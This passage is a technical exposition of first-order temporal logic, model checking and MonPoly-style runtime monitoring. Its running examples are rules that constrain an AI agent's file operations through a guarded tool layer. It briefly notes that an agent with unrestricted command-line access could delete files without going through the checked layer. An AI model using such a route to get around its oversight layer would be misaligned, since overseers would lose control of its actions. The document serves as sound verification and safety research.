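Under the three conflicting rules above, a violation is unavoidable once the agent creates anything. If the agent creates f1 at @1 and then does nothing, a monitor that evaluates the rules one by one reports the missed deadline only after time 6. A better monitor could catch this conflict at @1, but no monitor can do so for all formulas, because it would have to detect every contradiction. Bauer and colleagues prove this with the formula "next φ", whose violation is unavoidable after any first event exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

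Their own monitor is correct whenever it gives a verdict, but it sometimes outputs "unknown" when the outcome is already settled. The tools that Basin and colleagues describe use the time limits in a formula to calculate how long they may have to wait. That estimate can be too long, but the tools eventually report every violation.

Evaluating a formula on a finished trace is a different problem, and it is decidable. Bauer and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete for their first-order logic, in which quantifiers range over the values in the current event. A program can try the possible values of each variable in turn, storing only the current combination, so it needs little memory but can take a long time. The limit rule for 100 objects, written with 101 variables, has about 10^232 combinations when 200 files are live. For any fixed formula, the number of combinations grows polynomially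 with the number of values, but the exponent is the number of variables. The version of the rule that uses a count avoids this search, though no known algorithm is fast for every formula.

### Temporal operators that follow one object

Satisfiability is decidable for some restricted languages. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev introduced the monodic fragment in 2000, and *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic* collects the abstracts of their papers on it. In a monodic formula, every subformula that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The formula "for every o: delete(o) → once approve(o)" is monodic because "once approve(o)" contains only o. The second tiling formula is not monodic, because "next right(x, y)" contains both x and y. A monodic formula can relate two objects at one moment, but it cannot express that the same two objects remain related at the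 next moment.

The monodic fragment contains all of ordinary first-order logic, where satisfiability is already undecidable, so the first-order part needs a restriction too. It can be limited to predicates with a single argument (monadic predicates), to two variables, or to quantifiers that range only over objects that some relation already connects (the guarded and packed fragments).

Monadic formulas show why the combination works. With n predicates, an object has one of 2ⁿ possible descriptions at any moment, depending on which predicates hold for it. The formula cannot distinguish objects with the same description, so all that matters about a moment is which descriptions occur. Four predicates give 16 descriptions and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of descriptions. The number of sets is finite however many objects exist, so an algorithm can search the possible sequences of sets.

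*On the computational complexity of decidable fragments of first-order linear temporal logics* (Hodkinson, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2003) shows that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete even with one variable and "always" as the only temporal operator, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The monodic fragments with two variables or with monadic predicates, including "until" and "since", have the same complexity. Time limits can make the check harder. Adding an operator "n steps later", with n in binary notation, makes these problems 2EXPSPACE-complete, one exponential higher. Binary notation makes such formulas much shorter, since a deadline of a million steps takes only 20 digits instead of a million copies of "next".

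For monodic formulas without equality or function symbols, a complete proof method exists even when the first-order part is unrestricted. Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev, in *Monodic Temporal Resolution*, convert a formula into clauses about the first moment, every moment, steps from one moment to the next, and what must eventually happen, then try to derive a contradiction from them. The method can find a contradiction in any unsatisfiable formula, though it may run forever on a satisfiable one.

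A prover called TeMP implements a refined version. In *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems*, Dixon, Fisher and colleagues report that the computation required makes it hard to use on larger problems, even with monadic predicates. They reduce the computation by declaring groups of predicates where exactly one predicate in each group holds for each object at any moment. For example, a file might be absent, awaiting approval, approved or deleted. Grouping those four predicates leaves 4 possible descriptions of a file instead of 16, and 16 sets of descriptions instead of 65,536.

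If such a prover finds a formula unsatisfiable, the formula is also unsatisfiable in MFOTL, because MFOTL traces are a special case of the structures the prover considers. A formula it finds satisfiable may still be unsatisfiable in MFOTL. For example, no log can satisfy `for every o: once approve(o)`, but the formula is satisfiable if infinitely many approvals can happen at once.

### Equality and counting to two

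The limit rule is monodic, since each use of live(o) contains one variable, but it also compares objects with "≠". Degtyarev and colleagues report that adding equality in general removes the fragment's advantages. With equality, even monadic monodic formulas with two variables have no complete proof method. Guarded and packed monodic formulas remain decidable with equality, but the limit rule is neither guarded nor packed, because no relation connects the three files it compares.

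*Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (Hampson and Kurucz, 2018) shows that adding the ability to count to two can make satisfiability undecidable. For formulas with one variable and the operators "eventually" and "always", satisfiability on an infinite timeline with a constant domain is EXPSPACE-complete. It becomes Σ¹₁-complete if the formulas can also count to two, which allows phrases such as "exactly one object" and "every object except this one".

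With counting, a formula can describe a reliable counter whose value is the number of marked objects. The counter goes up by one when exactly one object gains the mark and none loses it, and down by one when exactly one object loses it and none gains it. Without counting, a formula could require only that at least one object gain the mark, so ten might gain it at once. A machine with two reliable counters can perform any computation, so questions about it are undecidable.

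Hampson and Kurucz also consider domains that can gain objects during a run but never lose them, with quantifiers ranging over the objects present at each moment. Satisfiability is then decidable on finite timelines, but the running time grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. On an infinite timeline it remains undecidable. The decidability result does not apply to MFOTL, because its domain is constant.

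### Registers and data words

Another approach treats a log as a data word, a sequence in which every position has a label from a finite list and one value from an infinite set. Without its time-stamps, the running log is a data word that begins (create, f1), (create, f2), (approve, f1). Formulas are LTL with a freeze quantifier, written here as "store", which saves the current value in a register. A test written "same" holds at positions whose value equals the saved one. The approval rule becomes

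always (delete → store (once (approve and same))).

Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, determine when satisfiability is decidable.

| Formulas may use | Finite data words | Infinite data words |
|---|---|---|
| One register, future operators | decidable, at enormous cost | undecidable, but a search finds every contradiction |
| Two registers, future operators | undecidable, but a search finds every satisfiable formula | undecidable, Σ¹₁-complete |
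| One register, future and past operators | undecidable, but a search finds every satisfiable formula | undecidable, Σ¹₁-complete |

The "enormous cost" again exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials.

Their proof translates formulas into register automata, which are finite automata that can also store and compare values. The automata need to run several copies of themselves in parallel. For instance, to check that no value occurs twice, an automaton starts a copy at each position, and each copy stores one value and checks whether it occurs again. The proof then connects these automata to counters.

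To imitate a counter, let each increment have a new value and each decrement the value of the increment it cancels. One register and future operators can express that every increment before a test for zero has a matching decrement. They cannot express that every decrement has an earlier increment. A decrement may therefore cancel nothing and leave the counter too high. Machines with such unreliable counters are weak enough for an algorithm to analyse their finite runs. The condition that would make the counters reliable is

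always (decrement → store (once (increment and same))),

which has exactly the form of the approval rule.

An author can avoid the past operator by starting from the creation of the file:

always (create → store ((always not (delete and same)) or ((not (delete and same)) until (approve and same)))).

The rule can instead require that, after each creation, the agent either never deletes the file or does not delete it until someone approves it. This version gives the same verdicts on the running log as the earlier one, and it belongs to the fragment that is decidable on finite data words. But it does not cover files that existed before the log began. To exclude them, the rule's author would have to require a creation before every deletion, and that condition has the same troublesome form.

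Quantifiers over stored values can also make satisfiability undecidable. According to *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012), this happens even with one register on finite data words if formulas can use the quantifier "some earlier value" or "every later value".

In *On the freeze quantifier in Constraint LTL*, Demri, Lazić and Nowak identify a fragment, called flat, that is easier to check. It restricts where "store" may appear around "until", and its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete, as for LTL. Rules that begin "always … store" are not flat. One example is the formula that no value occurs twice, which they propose for one-time codes in security protocols. But the negation of this formula is flat, and so is the negation of the approval formula that starts from creation. An algorithm can therefore determine in polynomial space whether such a rule can ever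 be violated. This method can't determine whether two such rules conflict, because that requires checking the rules themselves, which are not flat.

### Two variables on data words

First-order logic can also describe a data word directly, with variables for positions instead of objects. Writing x ~ y for "positions x and y have the same value", the approval rule needs only two variables:

for every x: delete(x) → exists y: (y < x and approve(y) and x ~ y).

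Demri and Lazić cite a proof by Bojańczyk and colleagues that two-variable logic with ~, order and "next position" is decidable on finite and infinite data words. The same logic with three variables is undecidable. The two-variable result is consistent with the table above because that logic corresponds to one-register formulas in which "store" can be used only in limited ways. It can express the approval rule, but not every condition needed to describe a reliable counter machine. Checking a rule in this logic is at least as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes, so the time required exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials.

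The stricter approval rule forbids any creation of the file between the approval and the deletion. As written, it therefore needs a third variable for the position of such a creation.

Each position of a data word has only one value, but an event such as spawn(p1, p2) has two. Bollig, Sangnier and Stietel (2024), in *On the Satisfiability of Local First-Order Logics with Data*, recall that full first-order logic is already undecidable when each element has two values. They regain decidability by letting a formula compare values only near a chosen element, where distance is the number of steps along shared values. If formulas may only assert that suitable elements exist, the two-value case is decidable up to distance two but not at distance three. These structures have no time order, so the results apply to a snapshot of processes with their identifiers, not to a log.

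### Where the four rules fall

| Rule | Monadic monodic fragment | One-register formulas | Two variables on data words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | inside | inside; future operators suffice if the log records every creation | inside |
| Deadline | inside, if each time-point is one time unit after the last | inside, on the same condition | inside without the time limit |
| Limit | outside, because it needs "≠" | outside as usually written, with one register for each of two live files | outside as usually written |
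| Descent | outside, because "once spawn(x, y)" has two free variables | outside, because spawn has two values | outside, for the same reason |

The descent rule is the furthest from all of these fragments. Its formula `once spawn(x, y)` permanently links two objects, and the tiling proof requires exactly this kind of link between columns. A single rule outside a fragment may still be easy to check by hand, and a trace with no events satisfies all four rules. But we lack an algorithm that works for every set of rules of the same kind.

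The approval, deadline and waiting rules can be checked with a simpler test than any general method, because each rule compares events about a single object. If a trace satisfies the rules and contains create(f1), we can erase all events about other files, keeping the time-points, and the rules will still hold. They hold for f1 because its events have not changed, and they hold trivially for files that no longer appear. The rules therefore allow a creation only if they allow it in a trace with one file. An ordinary LTL solver can check this using the three propositions "create", "approve" and "delete".

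The limit rule compares files, so one file is not enough. The author can instead search for a trace with at most n objects, much as the tool Alloy searches for small examples of a specification. Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil show that this bounded problem is decidable for first-order LTL, with complexity up to EXPSPACE depending on the encoding. Finding such a trace proves that the rules are compatible. If the search fails, a larger n may still succeed, except in certain fragments where Kuperberg and colleagues prove that every satisfiable formula has a finite example.

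Outside those fragments, the search may fail for every n even when the rules are consistent. Suppose the rules require the agent to create an object at every time-point and never to create the same one twice. An agent can obey both rules by creating a new file at each time-point, but on an infinite trace this requires infinitely many objects, so no finite n is enough.

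## Proving that a system which creates objects obeys a rule

An agent can obey rules that do not contradict each other, but it may still break them. Unlike monitoring, model checking covers every possible run in advance. It takes a formula and a model of the system, which describes the initial state and the possible steps between states. It either confirms that every run satisfies the formula or gives an example of a run that violates it.

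Suppose an agent can reach files only through a tool layer, a program that carries out its requests under these conditions:

- create(o) works only if fewer than two files are live and o is not one of them.
- approve(o), which a person has to confirm, works only if o is live.
- delete(o) works only if o is live and approved. It erases the approval along with the file.

A state of this layer consists of the live files and their approvals. Since "live" and "approved" are now stored facts, the approval rule becomes a condition on neighbouring states:

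always for every o: (live(o) and not approved(o)) → next live(o).

In words, a file that exists without approval still exists one step later.

For a system with finitely many states, a model checker translates the negated formula into an automaton, runs it alongside the system, and searches for a run that the automaton accepts. The search ends because there are only finitely many combinations of system state and automaton state to visit. In the tool layer, the search would never end, because the layer has infinitely many states even though it never holds more than two files. The first creation can lead to the state {f1}, {f2}, {f3} and so on, one for every possible name, and later creations branch in the same way.

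### Bounded runs and bounded states

Without the cap, no algorithm can check every such system. A program could use two folders as reliable counters by creating a file to add one, deleting a file to subtract one, and testing whether a folder is empty. A model checker for these systems would therefore solve the halting problem. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) proves that model checking is undecidable for databases whose actions can bring in new values from outside, even for formulas of the form "always p", with p a single proposition.

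A system is run-bounded if some fixed number limits how many different values occur in any one run, and state-bounded if some fixed number limits how many occur in any one state.

An agent that chooses a name for its report and writes only that file is run-bounded. It has infinitely many possible runs, because it can choose any name, but each run contains only one name. An agent that makes a temporary file for each task and deletes it before the next task is state-bounded, because it holds one file at a time, but not run-bounded, because it may use infinitely many files over an endless run. An agent that keeps creating files and never deletes any is neither.

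The bound applies to everything the state records. If the tool layer kept the approvals of deleted files, that list would grow forever despite the two-file cap, so delete(o) also erases the approval. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) argues that state-bounded systems are common in practice, because many facts do not last or the agent forgets old facts as it learns new ones.

Limiting the number of values in a state does not limit the memory needed to store it. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013), which models agents acting on shared data, points out that infinitely many names cannot all be short. There is therefore no limit on the storage that even a state with two names may need, and a program cannot check the system by generating all its states.

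Bagheri Hariri and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system is run-bounded or state-bounded. For a specific number b, a program can check the bound by exploring the states with at most b values, treating states that differ only in names as one, and seeing whether any step leads to a state with more than b values. If the system has no bound, repeating this check with larger and larger b never ends.

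A quicker test looks only at how the actions move data. It draws an arrow from one database table to another whenever an action copies a value from the first to the second, or uses a value from the first to obtain a new value for the second. A system fails the test if a cycle that can produce new values forever feeds another cycle that keeps the values it receives. For example, an agent might keep a template, make a new file from it at every step, and keep all earlier files. The test takes polynomial time, and every system that passes is state-bounded. A system that fails may still be state-bounded, for instance because it discards each batch of files before the next one arrives. A relaxed version of the test accepts some of these systems.

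### Recycling discarded identifiers

The proof method for state-bounded systems depends on the system treating names as arbitrary labels. The tool layer checks whether names are equal but doesn't otherwise use their contents, so if we replace f1 and f2 with f8 and f9 in one of its states, the same steps remain possible under the new names. Such a system is called "generic" in much of the literature, though Belardinelli and colleagues call it "uniform".

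If we ignore names, the two-file layer has only six states: no file, one unapproved file, one approved file, two unapproved files, one of each, and two approved files. These states are too coarse for the approval rule because they do not show which file survives a step. Going from "one of each" to "one unapproved file" could mean that the layer deleted the approved file, as it should, or that it deleted the unapproved file and withdrew the other's approval.

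The abstraction therefore keeps names, but takes them from a finite pool and reuses a name once no live file has it. The first five events of the running log, all of which the layer would accept, look like this:

| Event | Live files | Live files with recycled names |
|---|---|---|
| create(f1) | f1 | n1 |
| create(f2) | f1, f2 | n1, n2 |
| approve(f1) | f1 (approved), f2 | n1 (approved), n2 |
| delete(f1) | f2 | n2 |
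| create(f3) | f2, f3 | n1, n2 |

The last state is new with the real names, but with recycled names it is the same as the state after the second event, so the search can stop there.

Each of the two names is unused, unapproved or approved, which gives 3² = 9 states. Six of the steps between these states delete a file, and in all six the file has been approved. The approval rule therefore holds in every run of the layer, however many files the agent creates.

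Two names are enough here because each action affects only one file. For the general case, *Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues) cites a sufficient pool of 2b + n + c names, where b is the largest number of values in a state, n is the largest number of parameters of an action, and c is the number of names with a fixed meaning. The 2b allows for an action that replaces everything in the state at once. For the two-file layer, the formula gives 4 + 1 + 0 = 5.

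The number of states grows quickly as the cap rises. With twenty files and twenty names, the layer has 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion. The checker can reduce this to 231 by treating states that differ only in names as one, provided it still tracks which file is which during each step. The reduction is smaller if the state also records relations between files, such as which is a copy of which. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for their own logic, which can also express what each agent knows.

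### Why quantified objects must persist

Recycling does no harm to the approval rule because the formula follows each file only while it exists. A rule that the name of a deleted file never returns is different:

always for every o: (live(o) and next not live(o)) → next always not live(o).

If the real layer numbers its files 1, 2, 3 and so on, it obeys this rule, but the abstraction violates the rule as soon as it reuses n1. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that counts upwards forever and another that alternates between 0 and 1. Both hold exactly one value in every state, but only the counting system never repeats a value.

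Calvanese and colleagues restrict first-order LTL so that a formula can keep referring to an object only while it stays in the state. These formulas cannot distinguish a new name from a recycled one, and model checking them is decidable for state-bounded generic systems. Without the restriction, model checking is undecidable even if each state contains a single object. A run of such a system is in effect a data word, so checking that all runs satisfy a formula means checking that no data word satisfies its negation. This problem is undecidable for infinite data words.

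The restricted logic has no past operators and no time limits, so the rules need some rewriting. The limit rule causes no difficulty because it concerns one state at a time. The deadline rule can follow each file from creation to deletion, but it has to count steps instead of clock time. For the descent rule, the system can mark every live descendant when someone revokes a process, and pass the mark on to new children. This doesn't work when someone revokes a process that has already ended, because the system would have to keep a record of every ended ancestor.

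Branching-time logics describe the choices available in a state as well as single runs, so they can express properties such as "whatever has happened so far, the agent can still get every file deleted". Bagheri Hariri and colleagues concluded in 2012 that persistence was necessary here too, because they assumed that the first-order μ-calculus, a very expressive branching-time logic, can express everything that first-order LTL can, as is true of the propositional versions.

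Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) disproved that assumption in *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus*. They showed that model checking the full first-order μ-calculus is decidable for state-bounded generic systems, even if quantified objects leave the state. The pool then has to grow with the formula, to 2b names plus one for each variable. No fixed pool works for all formulas, because a formula with n + 1 variables can require a run with n + 1 different objects, more than a pool of n names can supply.

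| System | Formulas | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | Even "always p" | Undecidable |
| Run-bounded, where the same outside request always gets the same answer | Branching-time, quantifying over objects in the current state | Decidable |
| State-bounded and generic | Branching-time, with any quantifiers | Decidable, with a pool that depends on the formula |
| State-bounded and generic | Linear-time, following objects only while they persist | Decidable |
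| State-bounded and generic | Linear-time, following objects that may leave and return | Undecidable, even with one object per state |

The linear-time result also helps with monitoring. Calvanese and colleagues show that if no state holds more than b objects, a monitor for their restricted formulas can report every violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. After each event, the monitor model-checks all continuations within the bound. However, the trace has to list the live objects at every time-point. In the running log, f1 appears at @0 but not at @1, so under this logic it would count as no longer existing at @1.

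### Allocating memory

Programs that allocate and release memory raise the same questions, and Distefano, Rensink and Katoen developed temporal logics for them. *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* uses a presence predicate to express that an object x is deallocated, meaning that x is present now but has no counterpart after the next step. That logic follows objects through a relation between states, so two objects remain distinct even if one reuses the other's name.

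Recursion lets objects accumulate even if each part of a program handles only a few. A procedure can create an object, keep it in a local variable and call itself, so each unfinished call holds another object. *Interacting via the Heap in the Presence of Recursion* (2012) handles such programs if the number of objects visible at any moment is bounded. It reuses identities and renames objects where necessary, which leaves a finite description plus a stack of unfinished calls. A coding agent whose subagents start further subagents would have this structure if each subagent could see only a few files and waited for the subagents it started.

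A proof can also avoid bounds altogether. *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (2026) considers a program that waits in a polling loop, then allocates memory and takes on an obligation about what happens to that memory. The proof rule for allocation introduces a symbol for an arbitrary new location and requires the rest of the program to meet the obligation for that location, so one argument covers every location. The method has no automatic search that is guaranteed to finish, so a person has to guide the proof.

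### Any number of identical processes

Indexed temporal logic deals with systems made of many copies of one process. It adds quantifiers over process numbers to a propositional temporal logic. For example, "no two subagents write at the same time" becomes

for every i, j with i ≠ j: always not (writing(i) and writing(j)).

The proof must cover systems of every size. This becomes an ordinary model-checking problem if there is a cutoff, a size for which the result also holds for all larger systems. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes the cutoffs that Emerson and Namjoshi found for rings of processes that pass a token around. If the cutoff is two, checking a ring of two processes also shows whether a ring of a million obeys the rule.

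These results exclude the operator "next", which lets formulas count steps. The number of steps before the token returns depends on the size of the ring, so a formula that counts them could be true in a small ring and false in a large one.

Cutoffs also depend on how the processes communicate. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) attributes cutoffs for a controller and any number of user processes to German and Sistla and to Emerson and Namjoshi. It notes that systems where processes synchronise in pairs have no cutoff in general. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives cutoffs for a class of token-passing systems and linear-time formulas about any fixed number of processes. But for some families of networks, no single algorithm works for formulas about arbitrarily many processes.

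There can be any number of processes, but the number stays fixed during a run. For safety rules, a modeler can represent creation by starting with enough sleeping processes and waking one for each creation, because any violation happens after finitely many creations. A more serious limit for AI agents is that every process must be a copy of the same small finite-state program. Subagents don't fit that description, though a locking protocol they all use may.

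### What a proof can cover for an AI agent

Nobody has a usable formal model of how a large language model chooses its actions. A proof doesn't need one if the agent is allowed to request any action with any values in every state. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues include outside services of this kind, such as human operators, which may answer the same request differently each time. The proof for the two-file layer allows any request, so it covers mistaken and malicious agents as well as careful ones, and it remains valid when the developer replaces the language model.

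Only rules that the layer itself guarantees can be proved. It guarantees the approval rule by blocking unapproved deletions, and the limit rule by blocking the creation of a third file. It cannot guarantee the deadline rule, because the agent may create a file and never ask to delete it. If the layer deleted overdue files itself, it would break the approval rule whenever approval had not arrived. Another problem in the model is that an agent with two unapproved files can neither create nor delete anything until a person approves one of them.

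The proof also assumes that the layer is the only way to reach the files. An agent with unrestricted access to a command line can delete a file without calling delete(o). The model must also match the code. If the layer treats a few fixed names specially, the model can include those names as constants. But a layer that applies a more general rule to names, such as treating every name that ends in ".tmp" specially, is not generic, and replacing one name with another may change what it does.

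*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents based on language models, finds that temporal logic is the dominant specification language and model checking the most common algorithm. The survey also describes probabilistic model checking, which can verify that a property holds with at least a given probability. This requires probabilities for the agent's choices, and estimates from one set of tasks may not hold for another. Treating every choice as possible removes the need for estimates, but the result then can't reflect how likely the agent is to behave well.

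Full model checking may also be impractical in a live system. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks conditions on the agents' messages at runtime instead of proving properties of every possible state. It gives up completeness to keep delays short.

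## Monitoring with finite tables: the MonPoly method

A monitor needs only a formula and a log, not a model of the agent. MonPoly reads the log one time-point at a time and treats each time-point as a database, with one table for each kind of event, such as create or delete. It then computes the violations from these tables, much as a database system answers a query.

### Violations as rows of a table

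To check the approval rule, MonPoly evaluates its negation with the variable left free, as before:

delete(o) and not once approve(o).

At each time-point, the result is a table with one column for each free variable and one row for each violation. On the running log, the table is empty at the first six time-points and contains the single row f2 at @7.

No monitor could write out such a table for the rule itself, because the implication delete(o) → once approve(o) holds for every name that doesn't occur in a deletion. At @7, the table would contain every possible name except f2.

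A formula without free variables, such as "exists o: (delete(o) and not once approve(o))", has a table with no columns. The table contains either one empty row, meaning "true", or no rows, meaning "false".

### Formulas with infinitely many answers

Negation can also make a table infinite. At @2, `not approve(o)` is true of every string except f1, including strings that no event will ever mention. The table for `delete(o) and not approve(o)` is still finite, because the monitor only has to go through the deleted files and drop the ones in the approve table.

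In database theory, a formula is domain independent if, for every trace, it has the same answers over any two domains that contain all the constants in the formula and all the values in the trace. `delete(o) and not approve(o)` is domain independent, but `not approve(o)` is not, since adding the string f99 to the domain adds f99 to the answers.

In 2008 Basin and colleagues extended this definition to formulas with temporal operators. If every future operator has an upper time limit, only a finite part of the trace can affect the answers at a given time-point. For a domain-independent formula, the answers then contain only constants and values from that part, so the table is finite.

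A monitor needs more than this, because it also stores tables for parts of the formula. Suppose nobody may delete a file unless a scanner has reported it clean at every time-point of the last 5 time units. The violations are

delete(o) and once[0,5] not clean(o).

The whole formula is domain independent, but the table for the part that begins with "once" is infinite. Every intermediate table the monitor computes must also be finite.

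No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary formula is domain independent, even if the formula has no temporal operators. MonPoly therefore checks only the formula's form, and rejects some formulas that are domain independent.

### The monitorable fragment

In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues list the permitted forms and the table operation that evaluates each. The parts α and β of these forms must also be in the fragment.

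| Form | Condition | Table operation |
|---|---|---|
| p(t₁, …, tₙ) | each argument is a variable or a constant | pick the matching events and keep one column per variable |
| α and β | none | join: combine rows that agree on the shared variables |
| α and not β | every free variable of β is also free in α | anti-join: keep the rows of α that match no row of β |
| α or β | both have the same free variables | union |
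| exists x: α | none | projection: remove column x |
| not α | α has no free variables | exchange "true" and "false" |
| α and t₁ < t₂ (similarly = and ≤) | the variables of t₁ and t₂ are free in α | selection: keep the rows that pass the comparison |
| α and x = t | the variables of t are free in α, and x is not | compute a new column x |
| y ← Ω(t; g) α | the variables of t and g are free in α, and y is not in g | group the rows and aggregate |
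| previous α, next α | none | take the table from the neighbouring time-point |
| α since β, (not α) since β | every free variable of α is also free in β | update a stored table |
| α until β, (not α) until β | the same, and the interval has an upper limit | update stored tables and wait |

The formula `not delete(o)` alone is outside the fragment, but `live(o) = (not delete(o)) since create(o)` is inside it. The create events supply the names, and the monitor only has to remove those that appear in delete events.

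The condition on "or" is easy to break. Suppose an administrator can approve all files at once with an event approve_all, which has no arguments. The violations of the new rule are

delete(o) and not ((once approve(o)) or once approve_all).

After an approve_all event, the part in brackets is true of every possible name, so its table is infinite. The equivalent formula

delete(o) and (not once approve(o)) and not once approve_all

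needs only two anti-joins. MonPoly does some rewriting of this kind itself, but the procedure is incomplete.

The form "α and x = t" solves the problem with empty groups in the backup rule, where a user without any backup has no group and so escapes the count. The remedy gives every registered user an extra row with the number 0 and then adds up the rows for each user:

s ← SUM(c; u) ((c ← CNT(b; u) once backup(u, b)) or ((once register(u)) and c = 0)).

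Alice, who has no backup, now gets the sum 0, so she satisfies the condition s < 1 and the monitor reports her. Basin and colleagues use the same technique in a policy for the Internet Computer, a network of over 1,200 machines that jointly run applications. The policy compares how many log messages each machine writes, so machines that write none must count as zero.

All four rules have versions inside the fragment. The formula (c ← CNT(o) live(o)) and c > 2 expresses violations of the limit rule. The version with three variables can also run on tables, but it is wasteful. With three live files, joining live(a), live(b) and live(c) gives 27 rows, and the inequalities leave six, one for each way to assign the three files to a, b and c. The descent rule is outside every fragment discussed above that has a decidable satisfiability problem, but evaluating it takes only joins on finite tables.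 It also needs recursive definitions, which VeriMon supports and MonPoly does not.

### A rejected negation and its repair

The misplaced quantifier in the rule about published reports also causes trouble for the tool. An author might give MonPoly

publish(r) → eventually[0,6] approve(m, r)

and have it negate the formula, which gives

publish(r) and not eventually[0,6] approve(m, r).

MonPoly rejects this formula because m occurs to the right of "and not" but not to the left. As Basin and colleagues explain, no particular manager is responsible for the missing approval. If nobody approves report r1, the pair (r1, m) is an answer for every possible value of m. Putting "for every m" in front of the original formula doesn't help, because MonPoly finds no permitted form for its negation either. The author has to write the violations by hand:

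publish(r) and not eventually[0,6] exists m: approve(m, r).

The projection now removes the column m before the anti-join, so both tables have the single column r.

Basin and colleagues describe this step as rewriting the formula, but it also changes the meaning, since the original demanded everyone's approval.

Here the check exposed a misplaced quantifier only because the mistake made a table infinite. MonPoly accepts `delete(o) and not once exists p: approve(p)`, although this formula lets one approval cover every file.

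A user can run the check without a log. MonPoly prints the formula as it would evaluate it and, if the formula breaks a condition, shows which part breaks it and why. Basin and colleagues recommend reading this output even for accepted formulas, because equivalent formulas can require very different amounts of computation. For example, `exists x: (p(x, y) and q(z))` joins two tables that share no variable. If p has 1,000 rows with the same y and q has 1,000 rows, the join has a million rows. The equivalent `(exists x: p(x, y)) and q(z)` first reduces p to one row, so the join has 1,000.

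### Translating formulas into the fragment

Rewriting by hand takes effort and can introduce mistakes. The 2008 paper already contains rules that move a restriction from one part of a formula into another. Applied to the scanner example, they give

delete(o) and once[0,5] ((not clean(o)) and eventually[0,5] delete(o)).

If someone deletes a file now, then at every time-point in the last 5 time units, that deletion was at most 5 time units away. The added condition therefore changes no answers, but it limits the inner table to files that someone deletes. However, the original formula refers only to the past, while the new one also refers to the next 5 time units, so the monitor has to wait before it can report anything. For the same reason, the rule requires an upper limit on "once", since without one it would introduce a future operator with no limit.

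*Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries* (Raszyk, Basin and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to translate any first-order formula without temporal operators into two formulas that a database can evaluate with finite tables, provided the domain is infinite. The truth value of the first formula shows whether the original has finitely many answers on the current data. If it does, the second formula returns them.

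In their example, a shop looks for suspicious brands. A brand is suspicious if some user gave all its products the same score, and the shop wants the names of these users. But if a brand has no products, every possible user has trivially given the same score to all of them. The query therefore has infinitely many answers when such a brand exists and finitely many otherwise. The formula alone doesn't determine which case will occur, but the translated query can check this on each database.

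The translated formulas need tables that supply candidate values for the variables. An earlier method by Van Gelder and Topor cannot translate the query for the users. It can translate the simpler query for the suspicious brands alone, but the result combines every user with every score. For that query, Raszyk and colleagues use only the pairs of user and score that occur together in a review. They prove that this choice of candidates lowers the time complexity, and they confirm the gain on Amazon reviews and artificial data.

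A tool called MFOTL2RANF extends the translation to temporal operators. It adds a variable to the formula that has the value 1 if the original has infinitely many answers and 0 otherwise. The retrospective gives an example of the form

p(x) and (q(x, y) since r(y)).

This formula is outside the fragment because x is free in q(x, y) but not in r(y). At a time-point where r(y) has just occurred, "since" holds for every x, although p(x) still keeps the final answer finite. The translation distinguishes three cases, in which a value of x comes from a q event at or before r(y), from a q event after it, or, if there is no such event, from p(x). Even after some simplification, the translated formula refers to events 13 times, compared with three in the original.

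It is an open question whether the translation can cover inequalities, aggregations and recursive definitions. The approval and deadline rules need no translation, and the limit and descent rules use features that the translation doesn't support. When Basin and colleagues wrote their retrospective, they were still working on adding the translation to their monitors. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) instead loosens the conditions inside VeriMon. It argues that running the translation as a separate step before monitoring would be less efficient.

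### Stored tables on the running log

The monitor evaluates the formula as a tree. The current events supply the tables at the leaves, and each operator combines the tables below it. The operators "and", "or" and "exists" need only tables from the same time-point, but temporal operators need information from other time-points, so the monitor stores tables for them from one event to the next.

For α since[a,b] β, the stored table contains the rows of β, each with the time-stamp at which β held. At every new time-point, the monitor

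1. deletes the rows for which α does not hold now
2. deletes the rows that are more than b time units old
3. adds the current rows of β with the current time-stamp
4. returns the rows that are at least a time units old.

If the interval runs from 0 to infinity, the time-stamps are unnecessary and each combination of values needs only one row.

The table below shows what the monitor stores for the approval, limit and deadline rules after each event of the running log. The "Approved" column is for `once approve(o)`, the "Live" column is for live(o), and the next two columns are for the deadline rule.

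| Event | Approved | Live | Creations without a verdict | Deletions kept | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @0 create(f1) | none | f1 | f1 | none | nothing |
| @1 create(f2) | none | f1, f2 | f1, f2 | none | nothing |
| @2 approve(f1) | f1 | f1, f2 | f1, f2 | none | nothing |
| @3 delete(f1) | f1 | f2 | f1, f2 | f1 at @3 | nothing |
| @4 create(f3) | f1 | f2, f3 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 at @3 | nothing |
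| @6 create(f4) | f1 | f2, f3, f4 | f2, f3, f4 | f1 at @3 | limit rule: 3 live files |
| @7 delete(f2) | f1 | f3, f4 | f3, f4 | f1 at @3, f2 at @7 | approval rule: f2; deadline rule: f2 |

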